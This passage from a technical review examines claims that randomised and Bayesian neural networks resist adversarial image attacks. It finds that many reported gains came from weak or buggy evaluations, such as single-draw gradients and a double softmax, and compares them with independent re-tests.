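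Liu and colleagues also reported that, at an average distortion of 0.21 on VGG-16, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time without a defence and about 20% of the time against RSE. This comparison is fairer than one at equal $c$, but an average doesn't limit the distortion of each image, so the attack can change some images much more than others. The distortion was also small. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, 0.21 comes to about 1/255 for each, whereas the usual radius of 8/255 allows a total distortion of up to 1.74.

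In a smaller demonstration, Liu and colleagues used the attack to get one picture of a ship misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The attack needed the largest distortion against RSE for six of those classes and against one of the older defences for the other three.

### Averaging helped only against weaker attacks

Averaging 50 noisy predictions made RSE about 8 points more accurate than a single prediction when $c$ was below 0.4. When $c$ was above 1 and the average distortion was above 0.93, averaging did worse than a single prediction. Liu and colleagues suspected that most predictions were wrong at that level of distortion, so averaging made the wrong answer more certain, while a single prediction was still occasionally right. In theory, this reversal should occur for images that more than half of the noisy predictions misclassify.

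Averaging stopped helping just when the attack became strong, which casts doubt on the idea that RSE is robust because it is an ensemble. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* goes further and argues that ensembles are not an appropriate way to gain robustness.

### Adv-BNN under PGD

For Adv-BNN, Liu and colleagues switched to PGD with a fixed radius, so the results are easier to interpret. They used VGG networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143 and a smaller network for STL-10. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, and a radius of zero means the images were not attacked.

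| Dataset | Radius $\gamma$ | Adversarial training | Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 80.3 | 79.7 |
| | 0.015 | 58.3 | 68.7 |
| | 0.035 | 31.1 | 45.4 |
| | 0.07 | 10.3 | 18.6 |
| STL-10 | 0 | 63.2 | 59.9 |
| | 0.015 | 46.7 | 51.8 |
| | 0.035 | 27.4 | 37.6 |
| | 0.07 | 7.0 | 21.1 |
| ImageNet-143 | 0 | 48.7 | 47.3 |
| | 0.004 | 37.6 | 43.8 |
| | 0.01 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| | 0.02 | 7.5 | 24.6 |

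Under attack, Adv-BNN was more accurate than adversarial training by 14.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.2 on STL-10 at $\gamma = 0.035$, and by 16.3 points on ImageNet-143 at $\gamma = 0.01$. Liu and colleagues also claimed a 14-point lead over RSE on CIFAR-10, which puts RSE roughly level with adversarial training. On unattacked images, Adv-BNN was less accurate than adversarial training by 0.6 to 3.3 points. Each dataset had at least 7,000 test images, so Adv-BNN's leads under attack are too large to be due to the choice of test images.

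The baseline may have been weak, however. Adversarial training reached only 31.1% on CIFAR-10 here, while Rakin and colleagues measured between 39.1% and 46.1% on various ResNets, and Madry and colleagues' original model scores 44.04% on RobustBench under the stronger AutoAttack. Part of the difference comes from the larger radius, since 0.035 is nearly 9/255, and part probably from the VGG network. Liu and colleagues say that they did not tune their settings very hard, so a better-tuned baseline might reduce Adv-BNN's lead.

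They also tested a BNN without adversarial training and found no gain in robustness. They concluded that random weights improve robustness only in combination with adversarial training. The plain BNN's failure is weak evidence that random weights don't hide the gradient from PGD, because without adversarial training an image has so many adversarial examples nearby that even a poor gradient will usually lead to one. Adversarial training makes these examples rarer, so the quality of the gradient matters much more.

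### What 1,000 attack steps can show

Liu and colleagues attacked Adv-BNN with 20 steps of PGD, starting from the original image. As in training, each step followed the gradient of a single newly drawn network. Another defence had looked much worse when testers raised the number of steps from 20 to 100, so Liu and colleagues also ran the attack for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy barely changed after the first 20 steps.

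This check makes it unlikely that the attack stopped too early, but it doesn't show that each step went in a good direction. Liu and colleagues argued that the noise cancels over many steps, but PGD discards the size of each gradient entry before the noise can cancel, and clipping at the edge of the allowed region discards more information.

The effect is easy to calculate for a single pixel value. Suppose its average gradient is positive, but the gradient varies between draws with a standard deviation ten times as large as that average. If the variation is Gaussian, a single draw has the correct sign with probability $p \approx 0.54$. Let the step size be a quarter of the radius. The pixel value then wanders over nine positions, from $j=-4$ at one edge of the region to $j=4$ at the other, and in the long run it is at position $j$ with probability

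$$\pi_j \propto \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{j}.$$

The walk's average displacement in the harmful direction is about $0.26\gamma$, roughly a quarter of what an attacker with the true gradient would achieve. This average levels off within a few dozen steps, so 1,000 steps are hardly better than 100. The tester would see accuracy stop falling and might conclude that the attack had found the worst image it could.

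Averaging the gradient over 100 draws at each step would raise $p$ to 0.84 and the average displacement to $0.94\gamma$. Smaller steps would also help. Single draws with a step of $\gamma/16$ would move the value by $0.65\gamma$ on average, so Liu and colleagues' argument about cancelling noise is partly right if the steps are small enough. How much this affects Adv-BNN depends on how noisy its gradients are, which the 1,000-step check doesn't measure. Zimmermann's *Comment on "Adv-BNN"* (2019) raised this objection and, after averaging the gradients on STL-10, found no strong evidence that Adv-BNN was more robust.

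### The transfer test

An attacker can avoid noisy gradients altogether by crafting images against one network and using them on another. Liu and colleagues tried this with every pairing of five models: an undefended network, a plain BNN, an adversarially trained network, RSE and Adv-BNN. They measured how well images made with source model $A$ worked on target model $B$ by

$$\rho_{A \to B} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}[B] - \mathrm{Acc}[B \mid A]}{\mathrm{Acc}[B] - \mathrm{Acc}[B \mid B]},$$

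where $\mathrm{Acc}[B]$ is the accuracy of $B$ on unattacked images and $\mathrm{Acc}[B \mid A]$ is its accuracy on images crafted against $A$. The ratio compares the damage from borrowed images with the damage from a direct attack.

Between the undefended network and the plain BNN, $\rho$ was about 0.85 in both directions. Among RSE, Adv-BNN and the adversarially trained network, it was between 0.5 and 0.6. A direct attack at $\gamma = 0.035$ cut Adv-BNN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.7% to 45.4%. If $\rho$ is 0.55 at that radius, adversarial images made for one of the other two networks would cut it only to about 61%.

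A ratio above 1 would have been a clear sign of obfuscated gradients, because it would mean that adversarial images made for another model did more damage than a direct attack. The low ratios rule out that extreme case for the pairs tested. They don't prove that the direct attack was strong, since those images may also have been weak.

How well adversarial images transfer to another network depends on how the attacker makes them. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) compared images crafted against one ordinary network, against four, and against samples from an approximate Bayesian posterior. When source and target were both 110-layer PreResNets, the success rates were 34%, 51% and 89%. Against a VGG-16 target, they were 13%, 27% and 26%. A defence that withstands images made with a single network, or with one of a different design, may therefore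 fail against a better transfer attack.

### Gains for plain BNNs

Liu and colleagues had found no benefit from a BNN alone, but three years later *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reported large gains without any adversarial training. The experiments used German traffic signs in 43 classes and satellite image chips labelled by whether they show a plane. On the traffic signs, PGD with a radius of 0.10 reduced an ordinary network to 2.4% accuracy, while six BNN variants kept between 73% and 79%. On the satellite images, the ordinary network was 1.8% accurate under attack and the BNNs were 21% to 28% accurate.

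The difference is that Pang and colleagues crafted all the adversarial images against the ordinary network and then showed the same images to the BNNs. They list PGD as a white-box attack, but it was white-box only for the ordinary network; for the BNNs, it was a transfer test. They also did not test a second ordinary network, trained from a different random start, to measure how much accuracy any new network would recover on images crafted against the first.

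Their figures also look like those of a transfer test. The BNNs on traffic signs did better against PGD than against one-step FGSM, scoring about 78% against PGD and 59% against FGSM in one case, although PGD was far more damaging to the ordinary network. PGD fits its perturbation closely to the network under attack, so it can lose much of its effect on a different one. The largest change in each PGD image also averaged only 0.056, little more than half of what was allowed.

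Pang and colleagues suggest designing attacks for BNNs as future work. Their results show that an attacker who doesn't know about the random weights may be at a disadvantage, which doesn't conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding about an attacker who does. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) used a similar set-up on handwritten digits, generating FGSM images with one network and testing them on networks of the same design trained with Bayesian sampling methods.

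### The claims of later designs

Later inventors reported further gains over adversarial training and Adv-BNN. In *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) argued that adversarial training makes the networks sampled from a BNN collapse into one mode, so they no longer represent the different solutions a posterior should contain. They added a mechanism to prevent this and a training term that makes the network learn similar amounts from clean and attacked images. The table compares the CIFAR-10 tests behind each claim.

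| Defence | Random draws per attack step | PGD steps | Radius | Claimed robust accuracy | Adversarial training in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-BNN (VGG) | 1 | 20 | 0.035 | 45.4% | 31.1% |
| PNI (ResNet-20) | 1, implied by the attack formula | 7 | 8/255 | 45.9% | 39.1% |
| Learn2Perturb (ResNet-18) | 1, implied | 7 | 8/255 | 56.1% | 43.9% |
| Information-gain BNN | Not given in the abstract | Not given in the abstract | 0.035 | Up to 20% better than adversarial training and Adv-BNN | – |

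The accuracies in different rows are not directly comparable, because the networks, radii and attacks differ. Even comparisons within one paper sometimes used different networks. Rakin and colleagues listed RSE at 40% under PGD beside 49.1% for PNI, but the RSE network was a ResNeXt and the PNI network a widened ResNet-20. Jeddi and colleagues repeated the RSE figure in their table.

Like Adv-BNN, *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) puts an adversarial loss into a Bayesian posterior, but it studies linear regression, where it can prove bounds on performance.

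### Switching off the noise in PNI

Rakin and colleagues used PNI to train ResNet-20 with noise in the weights, then attacked the network with the noise on and off. Its accuracy under PGD was 45.9% with noise and 31.5% without, compared with 39.1% for ordinary adversarial training. Turning the noise off hardly changed accuracy on unattacked images. The learned weights alone were therefore less robust than those from ordinary adversarial training, and PNI's whole advantage on this network came from noise at prediction time.

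The noise mattered less on larger networks. A 56-layer ResNet had 46.3% accuracy under attack with noise at prediction and 41.6% without it, compared with 40.1% for adversarial training. A ResNet-20 with four times the width had 49.1% with noise and 43.8% without it, compared with 46.1% for adversarial training. Noise therefore added about five points in both networks, but without it the weights were slightly more robust than the baseline's in the first and less robust in the second.

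Rakin and colleagues concluded that obfuscated gradients were not the main cause of this. PNI showed none of the five warning signs they checked for, such as one-step attacks beating iterative ones or larger perturbations failing to do more damage. Its accuracy also stopped falling after about 40 PGD steps and was still higher than that of adversarial training at 100 steps. They reasoned that if a misleading single-draw gradient were protecting the network, enough steps would break it.

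The pixel calculation above shows why that reasoning fails. With a fixed step size, an attack on noisy gradients can level off far below its full strength. The checklist can also detect useless gradients but may miss noisy ones that still point roughly the right way. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* later used PNI as a test case for this problem.

In their black-box test on 200 images, the ZOO attack, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, succeeded on close to 80% of images against adversarial training and on 57.7% against PNI. Noisy outputs make gradients harder to estimate, so we would expect this drop even if the noise were only disturbing the attacker. This result therefore also leaves open whether PNI makes the network itself more robust.

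### The test that averaged 80 draws

Jeddi and colleagues addressed the single-draw problem more directly. They ran PGD with the gradient averaged over 80 random draws at every step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Under this attack, Learn2Perturb kept 53.3% accuracy, Adv-BNN 51.2% and PNI 48.7%. With ordinary PGD on ResNet-18, the figures were 56.1%, 53.6% and 49.4%. If both attacks were run on the same networks, averaging lowered accuracy by less than 3 points, and all three defences stayed above the 43.9% of adversarial training.

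This is the best evidence in the inventors' own papers that random noise improves the classifier itself. Its main weakness is that the attack was short. Jeddi and colleagues' standard PGD took seven steps of 0.01, each about a third of the radius. They don't mention running the averaged version for more steps, or report using random restarts or a different loss.

Their table comparing network sizes lists 54.62% with an error of 0.06 six times, for both Adv-BNN and Learn2Perturb on ResNets with 32, 44 and 56 layers. Another table in the same paper gives Learn2Perturb 54.84% on the 56-layer network. For the 32-layer Adv-BNN, the repeated value would also mean that PGD was less effective than FGSM, which reduced accuracy to 50.29%. A copying error is the most likely explanation, and it makes the comparison between the two defences unreliable at those sizes.

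Adv-BNN's accuracy also varied widely between networks in these tests. Under PGD, it was 53.5% on a ResNet-20 with double the width but only 28.1% on one with 1.5 times the width, where accuracy on unattacked images was 65.6%. Jeddi and colleagues took this as a sign that Bayesian networks need careful design for each architecture. It could equally mean that their training settings suited some of the networks badly, since they were testing a rival to their own method.

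## Independent re-tests with attacks fitted to randomness

In most of the original experiments, attacks on a randomised network followed the gradient of one random draw at a time. When other researchers later attacked the average behaviour of such networks across random draws, most of the reported advantage disappeared.

### Three gradients for one randomised network

Suppose an attacker draws $n$ networks from the defence's distribution. Let $p_k$ be the probability that network $k$ gives to the correct class of the current image. The attacker can then follow any of three gradients:

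| Gradient | Formula | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Single-draw gradient | $\nabla_x\big[-\log p_1\big]$ | Liu and colleagues |
| Mean gradient | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \nabla_x\big[-\log p_k\big]$ | Zimmermann, Jeddi and colleagues |
| Ensemble gradient | $\nabla_x\big[-\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_k p_k\big]$ | Feng and colleagues |

The mean gradient raises the average loss of the separate networks, while the ensemble gradient raises the loss of their averaged prediction, which is the defence's output. Researchers call both expectation over transformation (EOT).

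Averaging helps because the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose one entry has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1 across draws. If the variation is Gaussian, a single draw has the right sign with probability 58%. The average of 40 draws has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{40} \approx 0.16$, so it has the right sign with probability 90%.

These percentages understate the difference, because each wrong sign cancels a right one. If every entry has the right sign with probability $p$ and the loss is roughly linear, a one-step attack raises the loss by $2p - 1$ times as much as it would with the true gradient. This fraction is 16% with one draw and 79% with 40.

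The mean and ensemble gradients differ when the sampled networks disagree. By the chain rule, the ensemble gradient is a weighted average:

$$\nabla_x\Big[-\log \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_k p_k\Big] = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla_x\big[-\log p_k\big].$$

If one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and a second gives it 0.01, the attacker has already fooled the second and needs to work on the first. The mean gradient weights the two loss gradients equally, while the ensemble gradient puts $0.9/0.91$, or 99%, of the weight on the first network's loss gradient.

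Cross-entropy is also steeper for a network that is already wrong. Its derivative with respect to the correct class's score has size $1 - p_k$, which is 0.1 for the network that is still right and 0.99 for the fooled one. If the two scores respond equally strongly to the pixels, the fooled network contributes about 91% of the mean gradient but about 10% of the ensemble gradient.

An attacker who follows the mean gradient can therefore raise the average loss while barely changing the prediction. Lowering the fooled network's probability for the correct class from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the average loss from 2.36 to 4.66, but the averaged probability only falls from 0.455 to 0.450. Lowering the other network's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the average loss by only 0.29 but reduces the averaged probability to 0.255. For this reason, Feng and colleagues call the mean gradient a weaker attack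 when the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is. If all the sampled networks give the correct class the same probability, the two gradients are identical.

### Zimmermann's re-test of Adv-BNN

In his *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, Zimmermann tested Adv-BNN with averaged PGD (A-PGD), an attack that uses the mean gradient. A-PGD is unrelated to APGD, the step-size method in AutoAttack. He used the code and trained networks that Liu and colleagues had released, and first reproduced their results on STL-10. Problems in the published code kept him from testing CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143. His attacks ran for 150 steps, after which further steps made no difference, and Adv-BNN averaged 40 random draws for each prediction.

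The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first row is the baseline that Liu and colleagues reported, and the other rows are Zimmermann's results. For the two Bayesian networks, "PGD" means the single-draw version.

| Network | Unattacked | PGD, $\gamma=0.035$ | A-PGD, $\gamma=0.035$ | PGD, $\gamma=0.07$ | A-PGD, $\gamma=0.07$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, original settings | 63.2 | 27.4 | – | 7.0 | – |
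| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9 | 30.6 | – | 10.8 | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN trained with A-PGD | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

At $\gamma = 0.035$, averaging the gradient lowered Adv-BNN's robust accuracy from 37.6% to 30.3%, slightly below the 30.6% of a retuned ordinary network. At $\gamma = 0.07$, averaging lowered it from 21.1% to 8.6%, below the ordinary network's 10.8%.

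These figures show that Adv-BNN's original lead on STL-10 came from a weak attack and a poorly tuned baseline. At the smaller radius, the attack accounts for 7.3 points of the 10.2-point lead and the baseline for 3.2, which together slightly exceed the whole lead. At the larger radius, the attack accounts for 12.5 points of the 14.1-point lead and the baseline for 3.8.

Zimmermann does not report how many images he attacked. If he used 7,000, each figure near 30% has a standard error of about 0.55 points, and the difference between two such figures has a standard error of about 0.8. The gap of 0.3 points at $\gamma = 0.035$ could easily be due to chance. At $\gamma = 0.07$, Adv-BNN's deficit of 2.2 points is more than four standard errors, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain it. With 1,000 images, the same deficit would be less than two standard errors. These estimates leave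 out variation between training runs, which the comment does not report either.

The comparison on attacked images leaves out accuracy on unattacked ones. Retuning lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on unattacked images by 9.3 points, which left it 6 points less accurate than Adv-BNN. Settings between the original and retuned ones would presumably give results in between. Linear interpolation predicts that an ordinary network with Adv-BNN's 59.9% accuracy on unattacked images would score about 28.5% under attack at $\gamma = 0.035$ and 8.3% at $\gamma = 0.07$. Adv-BNN scored 30.3% and 8.6%, so it may have a small advantage at the smaller radius.

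Zimmermann also retrained Adv-BNN on examples made with A-PGD. Under the same attack, the retrained network reached 31.2% and 13.4% accuracy, compared with 30.6% and 10.8% for the ordinary network. The two were about equally accurate on unattacked images. This is the comment's best result for random weights, but Zimmermann cautions that the choice of training settings might explain the small difference.

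The retrained network's reported accuracy of 31.2% under single-draw PGD at $\gamma = 0.07$ looks like a mistake. It is the same as the network's accuracy under A-PGD at $\gamma = 0.035$, and it would mean that doubling the radius cut the network's accuracy under PGD by only 7 points, compared with 16.5 and 19.8 points for the other two networks. The conclusions rest on the A-PGD results, so this entry doesn't affect them.

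Zimmermann's re-test, by one author, covers only STL-10. It used the mean gradient, so the ensemble gradient might lower Adv-BNN's figures further. On CIFAR-10, however, Adv-BNN kept its lead over adversarial training in Jeddi and colleagues' test with averaged gradients. Their standard PGD took only seven steps, compared with Zimmermann's 150, and the networks also differed. Liu and colleagues' prior for STL-10 had three times the standard deviation of the one for CIFAR-10, which may have left more noise in the weights and therefore in the gradients.

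### Attacks on the posterior-mean network

Averaging gradients over 40 draws takes 40 times as much computation per attack step. *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Däubener, Frank and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by setting every weight to its posterior mean, which gives an ordinary network with no randomness. The attacker then computes adversarial examples for that network and uses them against the random one. In Adv-BNN, the attacker could read these means from the stored parameters $\mu_i$.

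For a linear score, the gradient of the mean network equals the average gradient. In other networks the two can differ substantially. For example, suppose a toy network computes $f(x) = w^2 x$, where $w$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nearly every draw of $w$ gives a positive slope, and the average slope is 1, but the mean network sets $w = 0$ and so has a slope of 0.

Däubener and colleagues trained BNNs by variational inference, without adversarial training, on small greyscale images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). A one-step FGSM attack on the mean network worked about as well as FGSM with gradients from five random draws on MNIST and seven on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, the mean-network attack took 88 milliseconds per batch, while the five-draw attack took 366.

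The comparison with PGD is more relevant to the original tests of Adv-BNN. Ten steps of PGD with one random draw per step, the method Liu and colleagues used to generate their training examples, did less damage than a single step on the mean network. With two draws per step, PGD was about as strong as the mean-network attack on Fashion-MNIST and stronger on MNIST. With more draws, PGD was stronger on both. Testing with single-draw PGD therefore made these networks look more robust than they were, even though some of the noise should cancel over ten successive draws.

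PGD on the mean network was a weaker attack than FGSM on the same network. PGD's extra steps fitted the perturbation too closely to that one network, so it no longer fooled the others.

Däubener and colleagues also used mean-network examples for adversarial training. On MNIST, this training took 134 seconds, compared with 1,067 seconds when PGD averaged ten draws per step. Networks were consistently more robust only when trained with PGD examples from five or ten draws. They recommend the faster mean-network method for comparing designs and the strongest available attack for training the final network.

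They also observed that their networks were often so confident that the probability of the correct class effectively reached 1, which left no gradient to follow. So they replaced cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which works on the scores before the network converts them to probabilities.

### Searches without a gradient

Random draws, over-confident outputs and discontinuous operations can all produce obfuscated gradients, which leave the attacker without a useful gradient. An attack that uses no gradient may still succeed in all of these cases.

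*Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti, 2021) compared three gradient-free attacks with PGD. The study was motivated by the theorem about vanishing gradients in BNNs, which Wicker and Laurenti had also worked on. If the average gradient vanishes, an attacker should look for a method that doesn't rely on it.

Their most successful attack was a genetic algorithm. It works as follows:

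1. Create a set of random perturbations that change every pixel by the full radius, up or down.
2. Add each perturbation to the image and score it by the loss of the BNN's averaged prediction.
3. Pick random pairs of perturbations and keep the better one of each pair.
4. Combine the survivors by swapping parts of their images, and occasionally flip the sign of one pixel's change.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then return the best perturbation.

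The other two attacks were ZOO, which estimates gradients from a model's outputs, and one that trains an ordinary network to imitate the BNN's predictions, then runs a gradient attack on that network.

Yuan and colleagues trained BNNs with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and with four approximations that need less computation. They attacked 500 test images per dataset, using a radius of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, the HMC networks kept about 95% accuracy under PGD, while networks trained with the crudest approximation fell to about 10%. The genetic algorithm was more effective than PGD against every type of network, by up to 40% against the HMC networks. ZOO was about as effective as PGD against the HMC networks. Attacking the imitation network was considerably more effective than PGD but less effective than the genetic algorithm.

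On Fashion-MNIST, the genetic algorithm was up to 30% better than PGD against HMC networks. PGD was slightly better against the others.

A white-box attacker has the gradient as well as all the information the genetic algorithm uses. If the genetic algorithm finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, PGD was using its information poorly. The HMC networks' 95% was therefore partly due to a failure of the attack. Yuan and colleagues use the theorem to explain this failure, since HMC comes closest to the true posterior.

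But their results could have other explanations. They ran PGD for only five steps, because each step averaged about 100 gradients. PGD also followed the mean gradient, whereas the genetic algorithm scored candidates by the averaged prediction. Over-confident outputs could have contributed. If the BNN's output rounds to the same number for two nearly identical images, ZOO's gradient estimate is also zero, which would explain why ZOO did no better than PGD. The genetic algorithm changes every pixel by the full radius from the start, so it is more likely to produce a detectable change in the output.

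Even under the genetic algorithm, the networks were still considerably more robust than the figures usually reported for ordinary training.

### The errors that *Attacking Bayes* found

In *Attacking Bayes* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2024), Feng and colleagues examined every paper they knew of that claimed robustness for BNNs, had public code and had not already been refuted. In each case, they traced the apparent robustness to errors in the attack.

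All the examined code applied the softmax function twice. Softmax turns a network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. An ordinary network outputs scores, and the attack software applies softmax to them before computing the cross-entropy loss. A BNN has to average probabilities, so it applies softmax itself, and standard attack software then treats those probabilities as scores and applies softmax again. With ten classes, a probability of 100% for the right answer becomes only 23%. If the network instead gives 100% to a wrong answer, the right answer's probability rises from 0% to 8.5%. The loss the attack computes can therefore range only from 1.46 to 2.46, while the real loss has no upper limit.

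Feng and colleagues found two further problems in the code of Carbone and colleagues, whose theorem predicts vanishing gradients. The attack followed the mean gradient, and very large scores caused numerical errors that made the gradient zero on a large share of the images. If the correct class scores 20 points above the next, the other classes have a combined probability of a few billionths, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1. Small changes to the image then leave the computed output unchanged. Däubener and colleagues had noticed the same saturation in 2020 in networks based on Carbone and colleagues' work.

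To fix this, Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while generating the attack, which turns a lead of 20 into 0.2 and restores the gradient. They then tested the resulting images on the original network. This is fair to the defence, because an image that fools the original network counts as an adversarial example however the attacker found it.

The table compares the published robust accuracy on MNIST with the corrected measurements, in per cent:

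| Training method | FGSM, reported | FGSM, re-measured | PGD, reported | PGD, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 96.0 | 11.62 | 97.0 | 2.19 |
| Variational inference | 93.6 | 51.45 | 93.8 | 0.07 |

The errors in the code don't explain the whole difference, because the attacks also differed in strength. The original experiments used a radius of 0.1 and 15 steps of PGD. Feng and colleagues used 40 steps, and they describe the collapse to nearly 0% as occurring at a radius of 0.3. But the original results already suggested a problem with the gradients, because PGD was less effective than a random attack at the same radius. The random attack, which moved each pixel up or down by the full radius without using the gradient, reduced the HMC network's accuracy to 85.0%, while PGD left it at 97.0%.

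Feng and colleagues hold that the theorem is correct in its infinite limit but doesn't seem to explain how real networks behave.

They found a different pair of errors in the code of Zhang and colleagues, who in 2021 had proposed a training penalty to make BNNs more robust. The attack computed its gradient from one randomly drawn network. Its PGD step size was at least 10,000, on pixels that range from 0 to 1, so every step moved each pixel to an edge of the allowed region. At a radius of 0.16 on MNIST, where Zhang and colleagues had claimed the largest benefit, correcting the attack lowered accuracy under PGD from 11.38% to 4.22%, and at a radius of 0.3 it lowered accuracy from 3.64% to 0.04%.

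The code for Wicker and colleagues' 2021 method, which adversarially trains a BNN using a modified variational objective aimed at certifiable robustness, contained some of the same mistakes. It applied softmax twice and followed the mean gradient. According to Feng and colleagues, these errors produced a robust accuracy of 40% for HMC on Fashion-MNIST at a radius of 0.1, when the correct figure was around 6%.

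### New tests on CIFAR-10

Feng and colleagues also trained their own BNNs. On CIFAR-10 they used a ResNet-18 and three approximations to the posterior: Monte Carlo dropout, Bayes by Backprop (which Adv-BNN also uses) and function-space variational inference, a newer method that optimises a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. The attack used 40 PGD steps along the ensemble gradient, with ten draws at each step. Each prediction was the average of 100 draws. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a radius of 8/255.

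| Network | Unattacked | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.12 | 26.45 | 4.23 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 94.75 | 37.17 | 5.25 |
| Function-space variational inference | 93.48 | 43.85 | 5.18 |
| Ordinary network | 93.46 | 23.95 | 4.74 |

Under PGD, every BNN was about as vulnerable as the ordinary network, and all four scored below the 10% accuracy expected from random guessing. FGSM results alone would have been misleading, because function-space variational inference beat the ordinary network by about 20 points there. Feng and colleagues needed no more than ten draws per step and did not need AutoAttack.

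None of these networks had adversarial training, so the results test whether a posterior over the weights makes a network robust by itself, not how robust Adv-BNN is. They agree with Liu and colleagues' earlier report that a plain BNN did not resist PGD. Feng and colleagues did not test whether random weights add anything to adversarial training and only cite Zimmermann on that question. They add that any robustness Adv-BNN has left may come entirely from the adversarial training.

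HMC does not scale to a network as large as ResNet-18, so Feng and colleagues tested it on a network with about 100,000 weights. On MNIST, attacks with a radius of 0.3 reduced the HMC network's accuracy from 99.26% to 0.57%, while an ordinary network of the same design kept 1.10%. On Fashion-MNIST, with a radius of 0.1, the HMC network kept 6.73% accuracy and the ordinary network kept 8.02%. They report no significant difference at smaller radii either. Blaas's doctoral thesis (2021), which they cite as the earliest negative evidence, had also found HMC networks no more robust than ordinary ones on these two datasets.

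The HMC samples may not approximate the posterior well. Feng and colleagues kept 100 samples after discarding the first 100, which is a short run for so many weights. They acknowledge that the robustness of larger HMC networks is an open question.

### Detecting attacks by their uncertainty

A BNN that misclassified adversarial examples could still be useful if it reported high uncertainty on them, since a user could then reject its least certain predictions. Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout helped to detect attacked pictures of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found three errors in that study's code, including a double softmax, and after correcting them found detection no better than chance. In their own tests, half of the images were clean and half attacked, and they measured accuracy on the images that remained as the network rejected more and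 more. A perfect detector would average 87.5% on this measure, a random one 50%, and one that rejected all the clean images first 12.5%. They designed an attack called PGD+ that spends 40 steps fooling the classifier and then 40 more lowering its uncertainty. Under PGD+, the three BNNs on CIFAR-10 averaged about 20%, so they were mostly rejecting clean images and keeping attacked ones. Ordinary PGD, which doesn't target uncertainty, was nearly as damaging, with averages between 20% and 23%. HMC did better on MNIST, at 60% under PGD+, but worse than random on Fashion-MNIST, at 41%.

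### Advice to evaluators

Feng and colleagues draw practical rules from these failures. An evaluator should attack the loss of the averaged prediction and remove any extra softmax. During the attack, random components such as dropout should stay on, while normalisation layers should use fixed statistics. In Smith and Gal's code, these layers used the statistics of each test batch, which could have helped the detector tell clean batches from attacked ones. The evaluator should also monitor the gradient at every step, which should never shrink to zero when the attack targets accuracy.

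If the network still seems robust, they advise increasing the radius. Any classifier must eventually fail, because at a radius of 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. High accuracy at such a radius means the attack is broken. If the network fails only at large radii, the evaluator should look for obfuscated gradients.

They also suggest attacking a fixed network built from the posterior's parameters, or a few fixed samples, and transferring the result. They did this with the cats-and-dogs network, where PGD's gradients had become small. They first attacked it with dropout switched off, then took 40 more steps to lower the random network's uncertainty, which reduced its accuracy to 2%. For models that resist PGD, they recommend AutoAttack and attacks designed for the particular model.

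Zimmermann followed only part of this advice in his re-test. He averaged over draws and checked that more steps made no difference, but he followed the mean gradient and did not try AutoAttack or a transfer attack.

### Replies and later tests

Carbone, Bortolussi and their colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to *Attacking Bayes*. Their extended paper appeared earlier, and it already reported lower figures than the first version. At a radius of 0.1 on MNIST, Bortolussi and colleagues measured the following accuracies, in per cent, for networks with one hidden layer:

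| Training method | Unattacked | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.4 | 37.6 | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| Variational inference | 97.4 | 62.3 | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 91.4 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 85.9 |

The new figure of 50.8% is much lower than the 93.8% under PGD that the first version reported for a different network trained by variational inference. Networks trained with HMC still look much more robust than ordinary ones.

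These attacks again followed the mean gradient, here over 50 draws, which may have made them too weak. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack agreed, which is some evidence against saturation as the explanation, because Carlini-Wagner normally works on scores rather than probabilities. However, a BNN that averages probabilities has no single set of scores for that attack to use. Bortolussi and colleagues also found that ZOO did less damage to BNNs than to ordinary networks. This is weak support, because ZOO did no better than PGD against the HMC networks of Yuan and colleagues, while the genetic algorithm found many more adversarial examples at the same radius.

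HMC may therefore give small, fully connected networks some real robustness at small radii. Their lower accuracy on unattacked images suggests that they learned smoother functions, which would make them harder to attack even if their gradients did not cancel. Feng and colleagues found no such benefit in their convolutional networks. Neither result applies directly to RSE or Adv-BNN, whose networks are far too large for HMC.

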